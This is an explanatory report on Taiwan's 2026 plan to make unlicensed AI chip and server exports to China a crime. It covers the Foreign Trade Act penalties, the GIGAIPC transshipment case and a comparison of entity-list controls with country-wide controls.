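# Taiwan's Proposed Criminal Ban on AI Chip Exports to China

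## What Taiwan considered in June 2026

In June 2026 the Taiwanese government was considering export controls that would cover artificial intelligence (AI) chips sold to any customer in China and make it a crime to send them there without permission. Bloomberg reported the plan on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Until then, Taiwan's controls on these sales had centred on a blacklist of companies, and a trader who smuggled advanced chips to China risked a fine for the export but no prison term. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed the plan in October. In the second week of December his ministry was still studying it, and no new rule had taken effect.

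### Chips, servers and permits

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. It processes the huge amounts of data from which a model learns, then does the calculations behind each of the model's answers. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, originally designed such processors to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an AFP story published by Hürriyet Daily News. The processors also suit AI because graphics and AI both require very many simple calculations that can run at the same time.

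Most AI chips are shipped inside AI servers, which are computers built around several of these chips, with their own memory, networking and cooling. An export rule therefore has to cover servers as well as chips.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms and has very few rivals in making the most advanced ones. Most of the world's AI chips are therefore made in Taiwan, and many of the companies that build Nvidia's processors into servers are there too, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Taipei Times. These companies include Gigabyte and Asustek.

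This geography makes Taiwan's own law important. Since 2022 the US government has required companies to get its permission before selling advanced Nvidia processors to China, and it applies the requirement to servers leaving Taiwan. But these servers can reach China without passing through an American port. The customs officers who might inspect them and the prosecutors who might bring charges work under Taiwanese law.

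An export permit is a government's permission to ship a controlled good to a stated buyer for a stated use (US law calls it a licence). Under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, Taiwan controls the export of certain goods on security grounds and calls them strategic high-tech commodities. The Ministry of Economic Affairs sets the controls, and its International Trade Administration issues the permits. The ministry also keeps an entity list, the blacklist mentioned earlier. According to Fortune's *taiwan moves to restrict china tech* (2025), Taiwanese companies need government approval to ship anything to a company on that list, which has included the Chinese technology company Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC since June 2025.

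Smugglers get around permits by diversion, declaring one buyer or country and delivering to another, often through a third place. Taiwanese officials usually call this "illegal transshipment". In the case that led to detentions in May 2026, for example, the authorities suspected that at least one batch of servers had gone to Japan and from there to Hong Kong.

### Bloomberg's report of 9 June

In *Taiwan mulling curbs on AI chip exports to China*, Hawkins and Wu attributed the plan to "people familiar with the matter", who wanted anonymity because the subject was sensitive. The reporters did not say whether these people worked for the Taiwanese government, the American government or a company. This matters because anyone close to a negotiation may have reasons to make a tentative position look firmer than it is. Kung's later statements confirmed the core of the story, so the doubt is mainly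 about its details.

The sources described controls on sales to all customers in China, in place of controls on particular blacklisted companies. This was the broadest change considered. Under a country-wide control, an exporter needs a permit to sell to any Chinese buyer, including a university, a cloud computing company or a newly registered trading firm.

One of the sources expected Taiwan to restrict AI chips with processing power above a certain threshold, much as the US does. Under such a rule, only chips above the threshold need a permit for export to China. Bloomberg's reporters gave no figure for the threshold. The level matters because Nvidia has previously designed slower chips for China to fit under American limits. If Taiwan's threshold differed from the American one, one government would control some chips that the other did not.

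The new controls would also let prosecutors charge people with smuggling AI chips to China for the first time. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026), which restated Bloomberg's story the same day for the technology site Tom's Hardware, called the plan a "criminal ban". At the time, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not a crime in Taiwan. Officials could warn a would-be seller that a deal might break American rules, but if the seller went ahead, prosecutors had to prove some other offence under Taiwanese law, such as falsifying documents. According to the Taipei Times text, this was often harder, so Taiwan could pursue fewer cases.

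"Ban" is a slightly strong word for this proposal. Bloomberg's sources spoke of restricting sales and prosecuting smuggling, and under an ordinary permit system a seller with a valid permit commits no offence. A country-wide control amounts to a ban only if officials refuse nearly every application, and Bloomberg did not report how readily the ministry would grant permits for China.

The officials were working on the plan as part of trade talks with the US. The two sides had already signed their Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*), but Bloomberg's sources said talks were still going on in June. In 2025, President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had pledged to address American concerns about export controls, without publicly detailing those concerns. Bloomberg's reporters ranked the plan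 among the most far-reaching steps his administration had taken to protect Taiwan's technology and security. They also reported that Singapore's government had shown no interest in AI chip controls of its own and was dealing with diversion through existing local laws, which is roughly what Taiwan had been doing.

### What was settled and what was not

The only commitment in the report was that Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of the American approach, according to one of the sources. The threshold was likely but not settled. Taiwanese officials had not fully decided how much of American policy to adopt, and negotiators still had to finish details before senior officials on both sides could review and approve the arrangement.

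All of that came from the same person, while the plan to cover every customer in China had more than one source. A reader in June could reasonably have trusted the broad outline more than any particular account of how far along the plan was.

How closely Taiwan would copy American policy was a major open question. Adopting a US threshold is fairly simple, but US policy on chips for China changes. If Taiwan tied its rules to that policy, it would have to decide what to do when Washington relaxed a limit or granted a licence to a Chinese buyer. Bloomberg's sources did not address whether Taiwan would grant a permit in the same case or make its own judgement. The report also did not give a starting date, a length of sentence or the name of the law that Taiwan would have to change.

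There was also some reason to doubt that the government would move quickly. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, then dropped the measure two days later. Lin Chia-lung, the foreign minister, said soon afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon, although he did not rule out responding to governments that harmed its interests. Bloomberg's reporters took the episode as a sign of unease about restricting an industry on which Taiwan's stock market depends. But the South African measure was part of a diplomatic dispute. A quick reversal of the China plan is less likely because it had the support of the United States, with which Taiwan was negotiating, and came amid a series of smuggling investigations in Taiwan.

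### The official replies

The ministry responded on the evening of 9 June. It said it would keep strengthening its management of strategic high-tech commodities in line with international trends, and that Taiwan and the US were still negotiating over bringing high-end chips under control, according to Newtalk新聞's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴？* (2026), a story from Taiwan's Central News Agency. The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) quotes the ministry's English statement to Bloomberg, in which the ministry referred to consultations on "issues such as the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control".

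The ministry had confirmed that Taiwan was discussing controls on advanced chips with the United States. It had not confirmed that the controls would cover all of China or that smugglers would face prosecution. Those details still came only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Neither did Nvidia, which the reporters had contacted outside working hours.

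That same evening the ministry published an updated entity list, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). The blacklist was still officials' main public instrument on the day Bloomberg described a plan to go beyond it. Investors paid more attention to the plan, and early the next morning Gigabyte's shares fell by as much as 3.2 per cent and Asustek's by 4.4 per cent, both more than the wider market, according to The Straits Times.

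Deputy economy minister Ho Chin-tsang added little on 11 June. He said the government would keep talking to the US about illegal transshipment of chips and related products, so that each side could meet its export control goals (Lai, 2026, *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China?*, Central News Agency).

The fuller answer came on 17 June in the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, where the economics committee was reviewing the ministry's budget. The questioner, Chung Chia-pin, belongs to the governing DPP, so Kung was facing pressure from his own side. 三立新聞網's *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SET, reports the exchange in detail. Chung began with the case of Super Micro, an American server maker, where investigators suspected senior figures of illegally moving Nvidia chips to China. He asked whether the goods had gone to Huawei or SMIC, the two companies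 on which Taiwan had imposed controls the year before. Ministry officials said they had not. Chung then asked whether it was enough for Taiwan to restrict sales to those two companies if the US restricted sales to China as a whole, and whether there should be criminal penalties.

Kung replied that Taiwan based its controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. He said Taiwan also cooperated when the US sanctioned particular parties. He promised to discuss the request for a tighter law with the cabinet and the national security agencies.

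Kung seems more decided in 中央社's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026), the Central News Agency's story of the same day. He said that the ministry had already started work on amending the relevant laws and would deal with the matter as fast as it could. He added that the national security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance (which runs the customs service) had to discuss the changes before anything could be final, because the changes affected their work.

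The two versions are compatible if the ministry had begun drafting without agreement from the rest of the government, which seems the most likely explanation. Either way, a named minister had now said on the record that a change in the law was being prepared. Eight days earlier, there had been only anonymous sources and a careful statement about consultations. But Kung did not confirm Bloomberg's description of the plan. He named no threshold, and he left Chung's question about criminal penalties to the discussions between ministries.

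Two weeks later, on 1 July, he was if anything more cautious. When Chung questioned him again, he said that the ministry would re-examine the 12 kinds of semiconductor equipment that Taiwan then controlled for export to China and would add to them as needed. The amendments needed further study because several ministries had authority over them, according to 中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026).

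### Main steps, June 2025 to December 2026

- 10 June 2025: Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list.
- February 2026: Taiwan and the US signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade.
- 20 May 2026: Coast guard investigators in Keelung uncovered the suspected smuggling of Super Micro servers to China, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前*.
- 9 June 2026: Bloomberg reported the plan for controls covering all of China, and the ministry confirmed talks with the US.
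- 17 June 2026: Kung told legislators that work on amendments had begun.
- 1 July 2026: Kung promised to re-examine the list of goods controlled for China.
- August 2026: Prosecutors charged nine people over 74 AI servers that they accused them of sending to China, Stan reported.
- 16 October 2026: Kung's confirmation of the plan, with criminal liability but no starting date, appeared in 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026).
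- 2 November 2026: The Legislative Yuan held a hearing on amending the Foreign Trade Act, as 許 (2026), in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, reported.
- 4 November 2026: Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported that the ministry planned to align its rules with the US rule on foreign-made goods.
- 19 November 2026: The US began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries, according to Stan.
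- 4 December 2026: Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan.
- 6 December 2026: The ministry said that it was reviewing wider controls on advanced chips but gave no details, Hürriyet Daily News reported.
- 8 December 2026: Kung promised severe punishment for illegal transshipment while the ministry continued to study the controls, according to 林 (2026), in *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制 龔明鑫：查出違規轉運將嚴懲*.

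## Why exporting an AI server to China was not a crime in Taiwan

Article 27 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act has made some unauthorised exports punishable by prison since 1993. It applies only to controlled goods bound for a restricted area, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs decides which goods and areas count. Until 2012 it covered every strategic high-tech commodity sent to China. In 2026 the ministry treated China as a restricted area only for twelve kinds of chip-making equipment, so Article 27 did not apply to AI chips or servers sent there.

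### How Article 13 works

In the English text of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), Article 11 makes free trade the default but allows restrictions for reasons ranging from treaties and defence to general policy. Article 13 sets stricter rules for strategic high-tech commodities. An exporter needs permission to send them anywhere, must declare the intended use and end user truthfully, and needs permission again to change either. Their owner also needs permission to move them through a Taiwanese port, bonded warehouse or free trade zone on the way to a restricted area.

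Article 13 leaves the lists of goods and places to the ministry, which must announce them in the government gazette and on its website. This rule appears in the official Chinese text of December 2013 and still applies. An exporter therefore has to read the ministry's announcement alongside the Act to know whether a shipment is a crime.

The ministry's announcement on controlled goods and restricted areas had five export control lists in a version from about 2022. The main list covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Another covers military goods, and the other three apply to North Korea, Iran and Russia. By January 2026 the Russian list also covered Belarus, according to the accounting firm EY's newsletter *安永稅務焦點* (2026). The dual-use list comes from the European Union's, which Taiwan adopted in 2009, according to *Taiwan's Export Control System* (Hanham, Dill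 and colleagues, 2017). Taiwan copies such lists because its legal status keeps it out of the international groups that write them.

Goods on none of the five lists can still need a permit. Taiwan added this "catch-all" rule in 2004 for items that a buyer might use to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The announcement lists eight warning signs, and any one of them brings a deal under the rule. They include a buyer on the entity list, a buyer who will not explain what the product is for, a price or payment method out of line with normal trade, and a last-minute change of consignee without good reason. The eighth is any other abnormal circumstance.

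Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter applies to the International Trade Administration for a permit, with the transaction documents and, normally, a written assurance about end use from the buyer or the buyer's government. The permit usually lasts six months and can cover several shipments. The rules are more lenient for places that are not restricted areas, and the ministry puts China in this group for most goods. An exporter who has shipped strategic high-tech commodities to the same buyer in one of these places at least five times in six months can get a two-year permit. If the importer and end user is a university or a government agency, the exporter can apply without the usual end-use assurance but still needs other supporting documents. Exports to a Chinese university can therefore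 qualify for this simpler procedure.

### The penalties

Article 27 is the only provision of the Act that carries a prison term. Someone who exports strategic high-tech commodities to a restricted area without permission faces up to five years in prison or a shorter period of detention. A court can impose a fine of up to NT$3 million (roughly US$100,000) instead, or add it to the sentence. The same penalties apply to redirecting goods to a restricted area after Taiwan has issued an import document for them but before they reach Taiwan, and to diverting imported goods to produce weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

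If an employee or agent commits one of these offences in the course of business, the company can also be fined up to NT$3 million. Article 27-1 then requires the trade administration either to suspend the offender's imports, exports or both for one month to one year, or to cancel its registration as a trader.

Unauthorised exports to any other place come under Article 27-2, which lets the trade administration, without a prosecutor, fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, suspend its trading for between one month and one year, or cancel its registration. The exporter can ask for a re-examination, which officials must finish within 20 days, and can then appeal through the administrative courts. Under Article 31, a suspended exporter can also complete deals it made before the suspension once officials have verified them, so a short suspension disrupts a company less if it already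 has many orders.

The English version of Article 27-2 mistranslates the third ground as covering a change in the use of imported goods to weapons production, which is already a crime under Article 27. In the official Chinese text of the 2019 amendments, this ground covers changes to uses other than weapons, so the two articles do not overlap.

### Twelve kinds of equipment

The ministry's announcement names six restricted areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and the "mainland area", meaning mainland China. But it limits the restriction on the mainland to equipment for making semiconductor wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. The twelve kinds are:

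- lithography equipment, which projects circuit patterns on to the wafer
- photoresist coaters, which apply the light-sensitive film that records the pattern
- photoresist developers
- photoresist strippers
- etching machines, which cut the pattern into the material below
- ion implanters
- deposition equipment
- rapid thermal processors
- chemical mechanical polishers
- cleaning equipment
- dryers
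- electron microscopes

For all other strategic high-tech commodities, the announcement treats the mainland as a non-restricted area. An exporter could therefore go to prison for shipping a machine used to make chips there, but faced only administrative penalties for shipping the finished chips. In November 2026, when legislators held their hearing on the Foreign Trade Act, 許 reported that the China restriction still did not cover integrated circuits or the key materials for making wafers.

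### Why Taiwan narrowed the restriction in 2012

Before 2012, China was a restricted area for all strategic high-tech commodities, alongside Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria. An employee who shipped any of these goods to China without a permit could go to prison for five years. In late May that year, the ministry was about to remove this liability for everything except the twelve kinds of equipment, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (Shih, 2012) in the Taipei Times.

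Chang Chun-fu, deputy head of the trade bureau (now the International Trade Administration), gave two reasons for the change. Taiwanese companies had long asked for it, and it would bring Taiwan's rules closer to those of the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which had separate export control rules for China and for countries such as Iran. He said that having stricter rules than other countries would put Taiwanese firms "in an unfair position".

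Chang's comparison supported milder rules for China more clearly than it supported removing prison terms. He told Shih that he was "not positively sure" that no other country used criminal liability to stop weapons-related transfers to China. A government can also have different rules for China and Iran and still imprison people who break either set.

Another official, Jeremy Shen, denied that the change loosened export controls, noting that the list of goods stayed the same and exporters still needed permits. But the largest fine for shipping to a non-restricted area without a permit was NT$300,000 (about US$10,000) at the time, so the penalty for ignoring the requirement had become much lighter. The maximum fine has since risen tenfold.

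The equipment that still carried a criminal penalty was a small part of Taiwan's controlled trade. Hanham and colleagues found that integrated circuits made up 93 per cent of the value of Taiwan's strategic high-tech exports in 2015, or about US$9.2 billion, while semiconductor manufacturing machines made up less than 2 per cent. These figures cover exports worldwide and do not show China's share, but they suggest that the 2012 change removed the threat of prison from far more trade than remained subject to it.

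The researchers thought that Taiwan had a strong legal framework but weak penalties, and they recommended raising both the criminal and civil ones. A Taiwanese official told them that many people in Taiwan considered the criminal penalties too low to deter violations. That was in 2016, when few people were thinking about AI servers. Chang had argued against being stricter than other countries. The American restrictions of 2022 later weakened that argument for AI chips, because they left Taiwan more lenient than the country whose companies designed most of the chips.

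### One buyer, two machines

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells an etching machine and an AI server to a buyer in Shanghai that is not on the entity list. The company ships both directly and declares them accurately, but has no permit for either.

| | Etching machine | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Is mainland China a restricted area for it? | Yes | No |
| Does the exporter need a permit? | Yes | Only if the server is on a control list or the catch-all rule applies |
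| Which articles apply? | 27 and 27-1 | 27-2 if it needed a permit |
| What does the responsible employee risk? | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both | No criminal penalty for the export |
| What does the company risk? | A criminal fine of up to NT$3 million, plus a suspension or loss of registration | An administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a suspension, or loss of registration |

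The maximum fine is the same in both cases, but only exporting the etching machine can lead to prosecution. Because the company declared the server accurately, prosecutors could not charge anyone with falsifying documents instead.

Putting the Shanghai buyer on the entity list would not change this. The company would then certainly need a permit for the server, but the mainland would remain a non-restricted area for that server, so the penalty would still come from Article 27-2. As the announcement is worded, the same applies to an unlisted good that falls under the catch-all rule because the buyer might use it in a missile programme.

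### Whether the server needed a permit

It is harder to establish whether the exporter needed a permit for the server. The dual-use list covers goods by their technical specifications, so the answer can differ between server models. A ministry task force decides doubtful cases. In 2022, for example, a company asked it to assess an industrial tablet computer, and its experts found that the tablet was not on the list. So the list does not cover every computer, although an AI server is far more powerful than a tablet.

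The ministry's next proposal, in 2025, was to add 18 items to the list in three categories: advanced 3D printing equipment, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. According to the Taipei Times, the semiconductor category included some chips but grouped them with low-temperature cooling systems and wafer-testing equipment. This suggests specialised chips for very cold conditions, such as those inside quantum computers, rather than the processors in an AI server.

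An official told the newspaper that the revision was meant to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and would require permits without banning exports. The ministry opened a 60-day comment period and planned to review the list again before issuing a final notice. It revises the list every year, so it could add AI servers at any annual revision.

Kung's statement in October 2026 is the best evidence that servers were not generally on the list. He said that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its export control list, 自由時報 reported. That would be unnecessary if all of them were already there. But he also said that sending the controlled hardware to China would then be a crime. Adding a server to the dual-use list would not make exporting it to China a crime, because the mainland would still be a non-restricted area for it. Kung may therefore have meant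 the narrower set of goods for which China is a restricted area. In that case, some servers could already have needed permits.

Smuggled servers are more likely to have needed a permit than servers sold openly. Smugglers often name a freight company as the recipient or change the destination at the last minute, and the ministry treats both as warning signs under the catch-all rule. The announcement defines possible weapons use by these signs, so officials would have a reasonable case for a fine even if the exporter argued that a server for a commercial data centre has nothing to do with weapons.

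Exporting an openly sold server probably required no permit if the server was not on a control list, the buyer was ordinary, and there were no warning signs. In that case, the exporter would not have violated Article 13 or faced a penalty under Article 27-2.

### Hong Kong, Macau and the GIGAIPC case

Hong Kong and Macau are not on the ministry's list of restricted areas. Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) treated Hong Kong as a non-restricted area in January 2025, in a case about computers for Iran. The judgment did not deal with Macau, but the same reasoning should apply. Even an etching machine for a genuine customer in Hong Kong would come under Article 27-2, unless the seller knows that the customer will forward it to the mainland.

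The defendant was GIGAIPC, a subsidiary the Gigabyte group set up in 2018. That December, one of its sales managers tried to ship computer equipment to a company in Isfahan, Iran. The first attempt failed because the airline would not carry the lithium batteries. On the second, a customs officer noticed that two products declared as display panels had computers built into them. The products were on Taiwan's list of sensitive goods for Iran, and GIGAIPC had no permit.

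The manager then agreed with the Iranian buyer and a Hong Kong freight agent to send the goods to Hong Kong first. GIGAIPC took them back from customs and created a new order, with a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient. The manager explained in a group chat that moving the goods straight from customs to Hong Kong and on to Iran would leave a record. On the third attempt, the goods cleared customs within days, and the freight agent confirmed that they had arrived in Hong Kong.

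GIGAIPC's lawyers argued that no one had proved the computers ever reached Iran. The judges held that this did not matter. They reasoned that the Chinese word in Article 27 means sending goods *towards* a restricted area, and that customs officers have to apply the rule before the goods leave Taiwan. A seller who declares Hong Kong as the destination can therefore commit the offence if the real destination is restricted.

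The lawyers also relied on the finding that similar tablets were not on the dual-use list. The court replied that the Iran list was a separate control list and was enough by itself. The lawyers also argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it gave the ministry too much freedom to decide what was a crime. The court rejected this too, because the judges thought the Act's stated purposes and its limitation to strategic high-tech goods gave people sufficient warning.

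Under this judgment, a company is not automatically guilty when its employee is. The court required GIGAIPC itself to be at fault, and found that its supervision was poor. The manager could approve orders of up to 100 units without her superior's consent, and the company could not show that it had an effective compliance system. When the lower court asked about its training and export checks, its representative said that hackers had locked the relevant files.

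Even so, the company's fine was only NT$500,000. Prosecutors had appealed for NT$1.5 million, the maximum when the offence took place, and called even that amount trivial for such a large group. The High Court upheld the smaller fine, taking into account that the goods were another manufacturer's products and that their quantity and value were tiny by the standards of international trade. The trade bureau had imposed no penalty for the second attempt because it regarded the matter as a minor first violation.

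If the same manager had sent AI servers to Shanghai through Hong Kong, the court's reading of Article 27 would not have helped prosecutors, because neither place was a restricted area for servers. If the ministry restricted the mainland, prosecutors could charge her, but unless it also restricted Hong Kong, they would have to prove she knew the servers were going on to the mainland. In the GIGAIPC case, they had her chat messages as evidence of what she knew.

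## The blacklist of named companies compared with a ban covering all of China

By June 2026 Taiwan's entity list held more than 11,480 companies, organisations and people. A Taiwanese exporter needs a permit to ship anything to any of them. An exporter who ships an AI server to a listed buyer in mainland China without a permit risks a fine and a trading ban but no prison term. A control on all of China would cover far fewer products, but it would apply to every buyer there and could carry a criminal penalty.

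### How the list works

The International Trade Administration keeps the list under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. It regularly meets with several unnamed government agencies to review changes, and takes names mainly from the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly governments, according to 中央社's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體* (2026), an official press release. Most names therefore start with an investigation abroad, and Taiwanese officials decide whether to add them.

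Exporters need a permit to sell to a listed company even for products that are not export-controlled, because the catch-all rule applies to listed buyers. The same clause of the ministry's announcement covers any buyer the ministry has specifically told an exporter about, so officials can require a permit for sales to a suspicious company before adding it to the public list.

Officials also review these applications more closely. In 貿易署's *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), an official flow chart, an ordinary application takes three working days. If the buyer is on the entity list or a separate watch list, or if officials have other doubts, Taiwan's missions abroad or other agencies have 15 working days to check the buyer and the end use. The agency responsible for that type of product has ten working days to judge whether the declared use makes sense. The trade administration then collects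 their opinions and those of American bodies that help with the checks, and considers whether the sale could contribute to the spread of weapons. Difficult cases go to an interagency meeting or a task force.

Customs officers stop goods bound for a blacklisted company if the exporter has no permit. But they can do this only if the paperwork names that company or they discover that it is the real buyer.

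The penalty for shipping to a listed buyer without a permit depends on where the buyer is. A company that sends an AI server to Huawei in Shenzhen faces only the administrative penalties in Article 27-2. The maximum fine is NT$3 million, less than many top-end AI servers cost. If the company sends the same server to a listed drone supplier in Iran, a restricted area, the employee responsible could go to prison under Article 27.

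### Huawei, SMIC and the later updates

The Diplomat (2025) reported that the trade administration added Huawei and SMIC to its blacklist on 10 June 2025, among 601 names from countries including Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and China. The administration did not announce the additions at first. The two companies and several of their subsidiaries appeared in the list on its website on Saturday 14 June, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and it issued a press release on 16 June.

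The United States had put Huawei on its own entity list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. For years American officials told Taiwan that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and in 2025 Lai's government reached the same conclusion, according to the Taipei Times. After Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants in China, Taiwan's own state watchdog, the Control Yuan, investigated whether the island's rules had gaps. It warned that the US might retaliate if Washington believed Taiwan was helping China develop its technology.

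The blacklist also covers some buyers outside China. *Taiwan SHTC Entity List Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for export compliance staff, reports that Huawei's Japanese company is on the list. A Taiwanese firm therefore needs a permit to sell to Huawei in Japan as well as in Shenzhen.

The trade administration added another 279 names in September 2025. The list then held roughly 11,000 names, counting back from later figures. Officials added 213 more in December and updated the list again in April 2026.

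On 9 June 2026, the day of Bloomberg's report, they added 265 names and removed 13. The new names came from Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. 林 (2026), in *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡*, identified three main groups:

- suppliers to Iran's drone and aerospace industries that were already under US sanctions
- North Korean technology and financial bodies, including Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation and Ryujong Credit Bank, which the US had sanctioned the year before over money laundering and sanctions evasion
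- Chinese and Hong Kong traders and shipping companies that officials believed were helping others evade sanctions, among them an import-export firm in Yiwu, a city in eastern China

This update had little to do with AI chips, and the agencies had already met to review the names, so it was probably a coincidence that it appeared on the same day as Bloomberg's story. But the Chinese and Hong Kong additions are relevant to the AI plan because they show officials trying to keep up with middlemen. Experts told 林 that governments had moved from listing the buyers they wanted to stop to listing the traders who supplied them. A government usually has to discover what a trader is doing before it can list them, and by then some goods may already have arrived.

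### One server and three possible buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer without a permit has an AI server that is powerful enough to exceed any likely threshold but is not on the dual-use list. The buyer could be Huawei, a Shenzhen trader that is not on the entity list, or a firm in a third country that will forward the server to China. The table compares the present blacklist, including the catch-all rule, with a country-wide control that makes mainland China a restricted area for AI servers.

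| Buyer | Type of control | What must the exporter know? | What must the authorities prove? | How could the seller avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Blacklist | That Huawei is on the list | For a fine: the exporter shipped to a listed buyer without a permit, at least carelessly | Sell to an unlisted company that passes the server on |
| Huawei | Country-wide | That the server is above the threshold and going to China | For a conviction: the seller knowingly sent a controlled server to China without a permit | Send it through a third country |
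| Shenzhen trader | Blacklist | Whether the trader is listed and whether the deal has any warning signs | For a fine: there was a warning sign that the exporter noticed or should have noticed | Use an established trader and ordinary terms |
| Shenzhen trader | Country-wide | The same as for Huawei | The same as for Huawei | Send it through a third country, or sell a server just below the threshold |
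| Third-country firm | Blacklist | Whether the firm or the final user is listed, and whether there are warning signs | For a fine: the exporter knew, or should have known, about a listed user or a warning sign | Use an unlisted firm and hide the final user |
| Third-country firm | Country-wide | Whether the server will go on to China | For a conviction: the seller knew that it would, or foresaw this and accepted it | Leave the onward shipment to the buyer and keep no record of it |

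For a direct sale to Huawei, the main difference between the blacklist and a country-wide ban is the penalty. Proving the offence would be somewhat harder under the ban, because Taiwanese law allows administrative fines for carelessness but generally requires intent for a crime. Intent should rarely be hard to prove in a direct sale, since the destination is on the seller's own documents.

For Huawei, the blacklist is also broader than a country-wide control with a threshold. It covers slower servers, spare parts and ordinary computers, which Huawei could buy without a permit under the country-wide control alone. So Taiwan has good reason to keep its blacklist even if it adopts the new control.

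The Shenzhen trader is the best argument for changing the system, because under the present rules the manufacturer may be able to sell it the server legally. The catch-all rule still gives officials some power over new shell companies, because the warning signs in the ministry's announcement include a buyer with almost no business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, and a buyer who refuses routine installation, training or maintenance. A trading firm that registered last month and wants a rack of AI servers but refuses installation would match several of these signs.

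A careful smuggler can avoid most warning signs by using a firm that has sold computers for years, agreeing to normal payment terms and accepting the installation visit. Under a country-wide control, the trader's history would not affect whether the manufacturer needed a permit. Officials would need to establish only what the product was and where it was going.

Sales through a firm in a third country are hard to control under either design. According to The Diplomat, the permit requirement for listed companies covers sales through third parties as well as direct ones. But officials have to connect the declared buyer with the listed one. A country-wide control makes such sales easier to prosecute, because prosecutors need to show only that the seller knew the server was going to China. They do not have to identify the final user or, under the High Court's reasoning in the GIGAIPC case, prove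 that the server arrived.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the seller knew. A seller who deliberately asks no questions can still be guilty, because Taiwan's Criminal Code treats people who foresee a result and accept it as having intended it. But if the buyer truly deceives the seller, the seller has committed no crime, and the buyer and its records may be beyond the reach of Taiwanese investigators.

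An existing exemption could make this route easier. Under Ministry of Economic Affairs regulations, some exporters appear not to need a permit to send controlled goods to unlisted buyers in Japan or the United States, though the English wording is unclear. These exporters include companies whose internal compliance programmes the trade administration has recognised. Japan was the suspected stopover in the May 2026 smuggling case. If Taiwan adds AI servers to its control list but keeps this exemption, a large manufacturer could still send them to Japan without an official checking the sale first.

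The US has responded to diversion by requiring licences for some third countries too. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Japan is not one of the five countries, so this wider control does not cover every suspected smuggling route.

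### The case for each design

A blacklist's main advantage is that it leaves most trade unrestricted. Exporters can still sell uncontrolled products to any buyer that is not listed, provided nothing else looks wrong. Officials need no technical threshold, and they can add a company at the next review without asking legislators to change the law. A listing also lets them act on evidence about a particular buyer, which is fairer to a Chinese hospital or university that has done nothing wrong.

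The blacklist's weakness is that new companies are easy to create. The Diplomat (2025) made this point in another article shortly after the Huawei listing, noting that China had previously used intermediaries and shell companies to get around import restrictions. Adding 601 names at once does not help much if the next buyer registers its company the following week. The list's length is also a burden, since exporters have to match buyers against thousands of names, many with several possible English spellings.

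McGuire (2025) argued for country-wide controls in testimony to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, saying that lists of companies could not keep up with China's rapid construction of chip plants and its "complex corporate structures". He was discussing chipmaking machines, which are large, need regular servicing and go to a limited number of factories. His objection to lists seems even stronger for AI servers, because a smuggler can resell them to almost anyone with a data centre. But servers are also easier to hide and move, so his confidence in country-wide controls applies less well to them.

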